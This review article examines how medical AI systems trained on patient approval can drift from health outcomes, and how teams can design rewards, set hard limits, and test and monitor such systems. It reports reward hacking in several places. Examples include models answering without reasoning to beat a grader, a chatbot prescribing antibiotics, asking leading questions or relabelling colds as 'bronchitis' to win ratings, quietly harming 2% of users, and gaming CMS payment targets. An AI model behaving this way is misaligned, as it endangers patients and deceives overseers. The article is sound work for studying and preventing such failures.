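| Model and test | Hacking, no penalties | Hacking, with penalties | Accuracy, no penalties | Accuracy, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same collection | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
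| Qwen2.5-3B, other collection | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same collection | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other collection | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly reduced hacking in Qwen. With 200 questions per test, all the changes in Llama could be due to chance, including the apparent increase on unfamiliar questions. The test for hacking also used the same phrase matching and word count as the penalties, so a model that had learned to hack in different words would have passed.

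The weights also reward some cheating. A correct answer without any reasoning still scores at least 0.5, because the penalty for answering prematurely is at most 0.5. Careful reasoning that leads to a wrong answer scores nothing. A model that guesses better than it reasons would therefore score highest by guessing, despite the penalty.

### Hard limits

Some actions should be forbidden however much reward they would earn. In the cough example, a rule against antibiotics without a medical indication leaves three replies. The symptom plan is the best of these on both approval and health, so it earns the most reward whatever weight health is given, even zero.

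Zhao argues that such exclusions should not be enforced only through large negative rewards, because a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty. A penalty of 10 points would lower the antibiotic's average reward to 81, below the symptom plan's 85. But an insistent patient might rate the antibiotic at 95 and the symptom plan at 60, and the antibiotic would still score higher after the penalty, by 85 to 60.

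A much bigger penalty would stop this, but it can still fail when harm is uncertain. If a drug combination kills one patient in 1,000, a penalty of 1,000 points for a death lowers the system's score by an average of only one point per prescription, and a six-point gain in approval would outweigh that.

Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits average harm. For example, a system could maximise approval as long as no more than 1% of patients with viral coughs receive antibiotics. Zhao warns that this may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that clinicians may need limits on the system's individual actions and the authority to overrule it. An average also doesn't show who bears the harm. In this example, the system would gain the most approval by giving antibiotics to the full 1%, choosing the patients who insist hardest.

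Software limits individual actions by removing the forbidden options before the system chooses. This is fairly easy for a system that picks one of 25 doses. For a chatbot, someone has to build a checker that recognises forbidden advice in ordinary language, and the checker will make mistakes.

The antibiotic rule works only where someone can judge the indication. A chatbot can't listen to a patient's chest, so its checker depends on what the patient describes. If the checker wrongly finds an indication in 10% of viral coughs, those patients get antibiotics and average health is +0.8 instead of +1. The problem grows if the chatbot also takes the history that the checker reads. Leading questions about fever and green phlegm would make more patients qualify, and training would favour those questions because they lead to better ratings. Once half of the patients qualify, approval has risen to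 88 and average health has fallen to 0. A stricter checker would make it harder for leading questions to qualify patients, but it would also deny antibiotics to some people with pneumonia.

Limits also cover only the harms that someone foresaw. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that a system can obey every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. For example, in the telemedicine ratings collected by Kambam and colleagues, patients preferred any prescription to none, so a chatbot barred only from recommending antibiotics could learn to recommend some other useless drug.

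Singha proposes reducing the reward wherever human raters disagree or the system's own value estimates vary widely. In simple grid worlds, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that faulty rewards coincide with disagreement. That assumption would fail in the cough case, because patients who all like receiving antibiotics would agree with each other.

### Separate signals for content and manner

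Patients' ratings are a good measure of whether a chatbot was kind and clear, but clinicians' ratings or outcome data are better measures of its advice, so a team can use each signal for the part it measures best. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a patient-interviewing system with two rewards. One scores the conversation after every turn on eight dimensions, including safety, and the other compares the system's final decision with the known diagnosis. A veto is meant to prevent the system from sacrificing basic clinical reliability for a better conversation.

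Rewarding each turn can also change what a system finds out before it acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) compares reward designs in three simulated tasks: approving repeat prescriptions, investigating acute illness and adjusting doses. Different designs can lead to quite different ways of gathering information about patients in the same condition. The tasks are simple enough for researchers to calculate the best policy exactly, and they do not test clinical performance.

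Scoring content and manner separately achieves little if the team then adds the two scores. Suppose content is scored 0 or 1, manner is scored from 0 to 1, and manner counts double. A kind but wrong answer with a manner score of 0.9 earns 1.8, while a correct but blunt one with a manner score of 0.3 earns 1.6. If the team multiplies the scores instead, the wrong answer earns 0 and the correct one earns 0.3, because good manners add to the reward only when the content is right.

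Ratings of manner are also useful only for comparing replies that give the same advice, because otherwise they partly reflect the patient's reaction to the advice. Even then, training on manner can change the content, as training for warmth did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Checks after training should cover the diagnosis as well as the treatment. A chatbot could correctly recommend rest and fluids but call a cold "bronchitis" because that name earns better ratings.

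### Approval as a tie-breaker

Approval can do less damage if it only decides between treatments that work about equally well. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a method that recommends a set of treatments instead of one. The set contains every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best, for instance

value ≥ (1 − ζ) × best value,

where ζ (zeta) is the loss that the team will tolerate. If the best treatment has an 80% survival rate and ζ is 0.05, the set includes any treatment with a survival rate of at least 76%. A clinician or patient then chooses according to side effects or preference. When there are several decisions in a row, the method values each option as if people will later choose the worst treatment in every set, so that small losses do not build up unnoticed.

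*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to trauma care and in-vitro fertilisation. It argues that a single recommendation is somewhat arbitrary when the data can't distinguish between treatments, and that this can undermine clinicians' trust. A larger set of recommended treatments shows clinicians that the choice is less clear.

The width of the set, like a weight, determines how much approval can affect the choice. If the cough assistant may use any reply within one unit of the best health effect, it can choose the symptom plan or the plain explanation, and approval correctly selects the symptom plan. If the tolerance is two units, the set also includes the antibiotic, and approval selects that instead. When the records capture only a fifth of the antibiotic's harm, a tolerance of one unit still excludes it, but a weighted sum with *w* = 4 chooses it.

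Sets of seemingly equivalent treatments are least reliable where data are scarce. If only a few patients received each treatment, nearly all the treatments may look equivalent, and clinician approval will decide between options that could differ greatly. Limiting the set to commonly used treatments, as some sepsis researchers did, also helps with this problem.

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*. They note that a set-valued policy does not let people choose a treatment that scores worse on the main reward. If that reward is survival, a patient who would give up three months of life to avoid severe side effects may never see the treatment they want.

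### Whose values should set the goal

Patients differ widely in how they weigh quality of life against a longer life. Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues (2026), in *Living longer or living better*, surveyed people at a German hospital who had been treated for head and neck cancer, which can affect speech, swallowing and breathing. Of the 202 who answered every question about priorities, 53.0% put quality of life first, 21.8% put a longer life first and 25.2% had no clear preference. A longer life came first for 12.7% of those over 70, 10.6% of those with stage I cancer and 24.5% of those with stage IV.

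No single weight could suit all these patients, and even one patient's own weight is hard to measure. About 61% of the same group mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a treatment that was hard to bear for even a 1% better chance of living longer. Most were also free of cancer when they answered, so they were not facing that choice.

Clinicians and their patients can have different priorities. Templin and colleagues cite an experiment in which both groups weighed six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how they would take the drug and how often. Providers ranked those last two features lowest.

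Patients have a strong claim to set the goal even though their satisfaction is a poor measure of care. They can't judge a prescription for a cough without knowing whether it is bacterial, but they only need to know their own lives to decide which effects of a treatment matter most to them. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, give the example of epilepsy drugs, which can prevent seizures but cause drowsiness. A student in a city might accept more seizures and give up driving in order to think clearly, then make the opposite choice after moving to the suburbs and needing to drive. A doctor can explain the risks of each choice, but medical data can't show which one the student should prefer.

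Asking patients about their values also gives a system less opportunity to gain from flattery, because the questions concern outcomes and come before the recommendation. As with symptom scores, the chatbot should not ask the questions itself, since it could steer patients towards whichever goal is easiest to achieve. Patients also need accurate information, because someone who wrongly expects a cure may accept side effects they would otherwise refuse.

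Patients' values should not decide everything, because some treatments affect other people. Antibiotic resistance harms others, and a patient's willingness to accept side effects doesn't settle whether they should bear that harm. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also considers other people in its proposal for chatbots that give personal advice. It proposes that companies offer a mode that aims for longer-term results, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals, with added constraints to protect others. Users could overrule its advice. The proposal concerns everyday guidance more than medical treatment, but a patient who wants to stop smoking faces the same conflict between what is pleasant to hear and what they hope to achieve.

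### Learning a patient's own trade-off

Some researchers build patients' values directly into the reward. Zhong, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Survival Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning to Evaluate Tailoring Variables*, developed a method called SAPP-Q-learning for patients who must choose between a longer life and a better one. If *S* is survival time, *Q* is survival time multiplied by its quality (from 0 to 1), and *p* is the patient's preference for quality, the reward is

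*Q* + (1 − *p*) × (*S* − *Q*).

A patient with *p* = 0 cares only about survival time, and one with *p* = 1 only about quality-adjusted time. If a harsh treatment gives 24 months at a quality of 0.5 and a gentle one gives 18 months at 0.8, their rewards are 24 − 12*p* and 18 − 3.6*p*, so the gentle treatment is better for anyone with *p* above about 0.71.

The method estimates *p* from a questionnaire with yes/no answers. It assumes that the probability of answering yes to each question depends on the patient's hidden preference, and it alternates between estimating the preferences and estimating how strongly each question reflects them. It then works backwards through the treatment, finding the best second decision before the best first one. Some patients leave the study before their survival time is known, so the method gives more weight to similar patients whose survival time is known.

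The researchers tested it on simulated groups of 500 or 1,000 patients who each faced two decisions with two options. Survival and quality of life favoured different second treatments for about half of them. In the easier scenario, the method chose correctly at both stages for more than 78% of patients, compared with 25% for guessing. In the harder scenario, it chose correctly at both stages for 61–65%, but about three quarters of patients in that scenario would have done similarly well on either second treatment, so many of the errors made little difference to the outcome.

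Zhong and Wang's newer method, APP-RL, balances a treatment's benefits against its toxicity. It allows more than two treatments and several stages, and it updates a patient's preferences as they change. They too have tested it only in simulations.

Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, extended the approach to any number of outcomes. Their method, LUQ-learning, gives each patient a set of weights that add up to 1, and calculates

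expected value = expected weights × expected outcomes,

multiplying each outcome by its weight and adding the results. Consider a patient who puts 0.7 on physical function and 0.3 on pain relief. A treatment with expected scores of 6 for function and 4 for pain relief is worth 5.4, and one with scores of 4 and 7 is worth 4.9. With the weights reversed, the second treatment wins by 6.1 to 4.6. The patient's answers determine the weights, and data from all patients determine what each treatment does.

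This separation assumes that, once the records and questionnaire answers are taken into account, a patient's values have no further connection with their treatment or outcome. The assumption would fail if patients who value comfort tended to choose gentler treatment and were also frailer in ways that nobody recorded.

Zitovsky and colleagues based their main simulation on a trial for chronic back pain. Simulated patients ranked three outcomes, rated their satisfaction with treatment from 1 to 7, and answered 12 questions that each offered two scenarios. LUQ-learning uses satisfaction as a clue to what patients value, not as the reward. If a patient's function has improved but their pain has not, and they are very satisfied, they probably care more about function. The table shows how much this method and three alternatives each improved patients' weighted outcomes compared with the trial's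 largely random assignment of treatment.

| Simulated patients | LUQ-learning | Training on final satisfaction | Equal weights for everyone | True weights known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.155 | 0.076 | 0.148 | 0.169 |
| 1,200 | 0.189 | 0.153 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| 4,800 | 0.288 | 0.341 | 0.277 | 0.303 |

Training on satisfaction gave the worst results in small groups and the best in the largest. But the simulation favored satisfaction, because ratings depended only on the outcomes each patient valued and random noise, not on flattery or unnecessary drugs. In a second simulation with up to eight treatment decisions, training on satisfaction did worse as the number of decisions grew, and LUQ-learning did much better throughout.

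LUQ-learning was only slightly better than giving everyone equal weights, so most of the improvement came from learning which treatments worked. Personal weights should matter more when treatments involve larger trade-offs between outcomes. Zitovsky and colleagues advise researchers to use validated questionnaires to ask about stable, long-term trade-offs instead of relying on passing satisfaction with treatment.

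### When patients and clinicians disagree

PiPrO, the method that Templin and colleagues propose, learns how much weight to give to patients and the wider community on one side and physicians on the other. They tested it on 10,000 invented cases. Each had one true outcome, such as whether a patient takes their medication, and two descriptions written by a language model, one from the community's point of view and one from a physician's. A small neural network scores both descriptions, and the combined score is

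α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score.

The system learns the weight α by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its predictions agree with simulated feedback from the community and physicians. The community feedback covers every case, but some of it is flipped at random. The physician feedback covers only a sample of cases and is biased towards predicting that patients will take their medication. The researchers trained only the network for the first 100 rounds, then let the system adjust α as well, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

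As expected, the weight shifted towards physicians as community feedback became noisier, and towards the community as physicians became more biased. When both kinds of feedback were poor, it stayed near 0.5.

However, the learned weight often did not give the most accurate predictions. When the researchers tried a range of fixed values, predictions were most accurate with α between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 in all four conditions. If only one group's feedback was poor, the system instead learned an α close to 0 or 1. It was rewarded for agreeing with people, and the weight that produced the most agreement differed from the one that best matched the true outcome. A hospital that let its system learn the balance from endorsements could have the same problem.

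The simulation also doesn't test the harder kind of disagreement, in which neither side is wrong. Templin and colleagues introduce PiPrO with the cholesterol drugs, which they say are such a case, but their simulated cases have a true answer, and the groups differ only because their feedback contains errors. Giving less weight to the less accurate group makes sense for a prediction, but not when a patient would rather take a weekly injection than a daily pill, because that preference is not a mistake. PiPrO's single α would also apply the same balance to every case, although the cancer survivors in Thomsen and colleagues' survey disagreed among themselves about what treatment was for.

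## Testing the choice before and after release

A reward that combines several signals sensibly may still not improve patients' health, so a team must test the finished system. Zhao arranges the evidence the team needs in six steps, called the evidence ladder.

| Step | What the team does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Reviews the goal, actions and reward with clinicians and patients | Whether the goal makes clinical sense | Whether the data can teach a system to reach it |
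| 2. Identification | Checks records for confounding, gaps and rarely used treatments | Which treatments the records can compare | Whether a new policy is better |
| 3. Estimation | Values the policy from past records, by several methods | Whether the policy looks promising | What happens when people use it |
| 4. Stress testing | Varies the reward weights, patient groups, hospitals and assumptions | Where the policy stops being acceptable | Failures that nobody thought to test |
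| 5. Prospective evaluation | Runs the system in live care, ending with a controlled study | Whether using it improves health in that setting | Rare or late harms, or results elsewhere |
| 6. Monitoring | Tracks recommendations, outcomes and overrides after release | Whether results are changing | What caused the change |

The early steps catch mistakes with little effort. For example, hospital records may list a drug that a doctor ordered but the patient never received, and a system trained on them would attribute whatever happened next to the order. Zhao also recommends testing on other hospitals and later years, because a random sample of patients from the training hospitals does not show how practice differs between hospitals or changes over time. If two methods of estimating a policy's value give different results, the team should report the difference as a finding.

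From the fifth step on, the team is testing the joint decisions of clinicians and the policy, because clinicians accept some recommendations, change others and ignore the rest. Most research on reinforcement learning in healthcare stops before the fifth step. Zhao wants researchers to state the highest step their study reached, so that nobody mistakes an estimate from old records for evidence that patients did better.

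### Keeping the judging measure out of training

If a team trains a system on star ratings and then judges it on star ratings, a higher score shows only that the training worked. In the cough example, approval rose while health got worse. The team needs a measure that the system was not trained to raise, preferably a measure of the original goal.

Testing on new patients does not solve this, because new patients with colds will probably like antibiotics as much as the earlier ones did. A team that trains on health outcomes should likewise test on a different outcome. It might train on symptoms at two weeks and test on hospital admissions and physical function at three months.

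When a team picks the version with the highest test score, that score also tends to overstate how good the version is. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each test score has a standard error of one point. The top scorer will typically be about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone. The team should therefore test the chosen version again on patients whose data were not used to choose it.

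### NOHARM, a test for dangerous advice

A team can check a system's advice for dangerous errors before any patient follows it. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. The test has 100 cases in ten specialties, and ten variants of each case with changed details that should not affect the advice.

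Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A system makes an error if it recommends an action rated 3 or lower, or leaves out one rated 7 or higher. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The search-based tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than inaction. All the models did worse on the variants, a weakness that stress testing should cover.

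No patient followed the advice, so these figures are not rates of injury. The grading software often counts an action as missing when an answer only implies it, and a competent doctor would take some of those actions without being told. NOHARM compares answers with the judgments of a panel of physicians, so it measures a careful form of clinician approval. It is therefore a good independent check on a system trained on patients' ratings, but a weaker one on a system trained on physicians' rubrics, because an error that most physicians share would pass both the rubrics and NOHARM.

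The researchers keep some of the cases private. When they deliberately trained two models on the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones.

They also asked 101 generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each, and varied the level of access to AI from case to case in a balanced order. Access to AI raised the panel's ratings of the plans. However, physicians often left out good recommendations that the AI had made, and with AI they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

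### Silent running, staged release and randomised trials

In *silent running*, the system records its recommendations on live cases without showing them to anyone. The team can count how often the system would have disagreed with clinicians, at no risk to patients, but can't learn whether the advice helps, because nobody acts on it. Silent running suits a dosing system better than a chatbot, since a patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply.

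In a *staged release*, a few clinicians or clinics use the system first. This limits the damage from a fault and exposes practical problems, but patients' health may change after the release for other reasons, such as the season or a change of staff.

A *randomised trial* avoids this problem by choosing at random who uses the system. A hospital can combine the last two methods by drawing lots for which clinics get the system first. For low-risk actions such as exercise reminders, an app can randomise each day whether a person receives one.

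### The Kenyan trials

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used all three methods to evaluate AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to review clinical officers' notes. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda wrote instructions for the model but did not train it, so the evaluations compare ways of judging a system, not training targets.

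*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of nearly 40,000 visits, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it silently for the rest, recording alerts that those clinicians did not see. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and told them how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

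By then Penda had made unresolved alerts a target, so the study needed a separate measure. Physicians who did not know about the tool reviewed notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. When GPT-4.1 reviewed notes, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the larger reduction, because a language model had already judged the notes during the visit.

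Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a later, larger trial that measured patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, it was one of the first randomised trials worldwide to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

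| Signal | Earlier study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' opinion of the tool | All 36 who answered a survey said it improved care | – |
| Physicians' judgement of care | 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Patient satisfaction | – | No detectable difference |
| Patients' health | Not feeling better after about a week: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

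Neither difference in health was statistically significant. In the trial, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment mattered because the mix of clinics differed between the groups, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others.

Judged by physicians' ratings alone, AI Consult would have looked like a clear success. The trial did not show a clear benefit to patients' health, but this does not mean that better decisions are useless. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, and the trial was designed to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians also fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 red-alert cases that experts reviewed,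 although the experts considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

Some of the outcome measures may also be flawed. In the earlier study, only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they wanted. Return visits could be affected in the same way, so a tool that prevented unnecessary prescriptions might raise the recorded failure rate without harming anyone.

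### Warning signs after release

Zhao recommends monitoring the system's actions, clinicians' overrides, data quality and health outcomes in each patient group. Five changes deserve particular attention in a system trained on clinician approval.

| Warning sign | Measurement that reveals it | Harmless explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rises but outcomes stay flat | Ratings and a health outcome for the same patients, compared across versions | The outcome needs more time or more patients |
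| More prescriptions of what patients request | Share of requests granted when guidelines advise against the treatment | Patients are sicker, or the guideline has changed |
| Good averages, with harm in a small group | Outcomes in groups chosen in advance, and a clinical review of random conversations | Chance, especially after checking many groups |
| More agreement after pushback | Fixed test conversations in which the user objects, wrongly in half and rightly in half | The old version was too stubborn |
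| Falling response rates | Share of questionnaires returned, by version and initial illness, with calls to a random sample of non-responders | Patients recovered and lost interest |

All five measurements need a pre-release baseline. The pushback test should also be a condition of release, because OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o without requiring a test for sycophancy.

Prescribing data usually arrive long before health outcomes. The team should count antibiotic prescriptions per 100 patients with a cough, whatever the recorded diagnosis, as well as per 100 patients diagnosed with a cold. Otherwise, a system that relabels colds as bronchitis would appear to prescribe more carefully.

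If clinicians override the AI less often, its advice may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it. An independent review of a random sample of accepted recommendations would help to tell which.

### Finding harm to 2% of users

Williams and colleagues' simulated experiment showed that a model can learn to harm 2% of users while treating everyone else well. Comparing averages is a poor way to detect this. Suppose 5% of patients normally need emergency care within 30 days, and a new version doubles that rate for the vulnerable 2%. The overall rate becomes

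0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 10% = 5.1%.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of a trial needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. The table also includes a version that quadruples the rate in the vulnerable group.

| Emergency rate in the vulnerable 2% | Patients per arm, comparing everyone | Vulnerable patients per arm, comparing only them | Users per arm needed to find them |
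|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 753,000 | 432 | 21,600 |
| 20% | 85,200 | 73 | 3,650 |

Comparing everyone in the first case would take about 1.5 million patients. If the trial randomised clinicians and lost some patients, as the Kenyan trial's planners assumed, it would need about 2.5 million. The Kenyan trial had almost no chance of finding such a problem, because if AI Consult had doubled treatment failure in 2% of patients, it would have caused about two extra failures in the whole trial.

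The smaller samples are enough only if the team can identify vulnerable people before it sees the results. If only half of the patients it flags are vulnerable, the flagged group's average emergency rate rises to 7.5% instead of 10%, and each arm needs about 1,470 flagged patients. Searching 50 groups afterwards can't replace identifying vulnerable people in advance, because two or three groups would differ significantly by chance.

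Reviewers can find the problem much sooner by reading conversations. If 2% of conversations contain harmful advice that a reviewer would recognise, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A team can repeat this check for every new version, but it would not show that anyone was injured, and reviewers may miss harmful advice that sounds caring.

### When to withdraw a system

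Before release, the team should write down what would make it withdraw the system, who can order the withdrawal, and which version it would restore. In the Kenyan trial, investigators had to report serious adverse events to an independent safety board within 48 hours, and the board could recommend suspending or ending the trial. Zhao says that material drift should trigger a review, a return to the earlier version or a new prospective evaluation, but does not set numerical thresholds. The following triggers would be reasonable.

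- *A serious injury or a broken limit.* The team suspends the system after one confirmed case in which its advice caused death or serious injury, or in which it broke a hard limit.
- *Worse health.* The team restores the previous version if a health outcome worsens by more than a margin fixed in advance, however much approval has risen.
- *Lost evidence.* The team stops expanding the release and training on new feedback if too few patients return their questionnaires to judge the results.

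The second trigger will sometimes cause false alarms. If nothing has changed, testing for a difference ten times at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. That risk may be acceptable for an update, because restoring a version that worked well does patients little harm.

Removing a system altogether is a harder decision, because care without it may be worse. In Penda's earlier study, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult recorded several red alerts that the clinician could not see because the system was running silently. The team should compare the system with the care that patients would otherwise receive.

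A trial that finds no serious harms can also miss rare ones. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial attributed no serious adverse events to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in the tool group. When a study of *n* patients finds no events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 6 in 10,000. At that rate, Penda's 400,000 visits a year would produce roughly 250 serious events. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

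### Outcomes that Medicare pays for

In July 2026, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began ACCESS, a ten-year test of paying organisations that use technology, which can include AI, to manage chronic conditions. These organisations must measure the outcomes listed in CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. For heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, these outcomes include blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and a measure of blood sugar. For chronic muscle and joint pain, patients report the pain's intensity, its interference with their lives and their physical function. For depression and anxiety, they complete symptom questionnaires.

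These are surrogate endpoints and patient-reported outcomes, and payment does not depend on satisfaction ratings. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that the programme will add chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorder and quitting tobacco.

Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, a patient meets the blood pressure target with a final systolic reading below 130 mm Hg or at least 15 mm Hg below the starting value. CMS withholds half of the annual payment until the year ends. An organisation can earn full payment if at least half of its patients meet every required target, while one with a 40% success rate would earn at most 80% of it. Patients who drop out or lose contact count as failures, so organisations are not rewarded for losing patients whom the treatment does not help. CMS also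 monitors for excessive treatment and can remove organisations that persist with it.

The rules can still be gamed. For heart and metabolic conditions, organisations can submit final results up to 90 days early, and a success still counts if the patient later gets worse. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure averages 133 mm Hg, with a standard deviation of 8 between readings. A single reading has a 35% chance of falling below 130, but the chance that at least one of four independent readings will do so is 83%. A system trained to maximise payment could learn to submit results just after a reading that is low by chance. CMS collects later readings for monitoring, and these could expose the pattern.

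Meeting the targets also does not show that the software worked, because the payment formula has no comparison group. People often seek help when their pain or blood pressure is unusually high, and many would improve without the software. A developer could run a randomised trial, using the required measurements as outcomes, to find out how much of the improvement its system caused.
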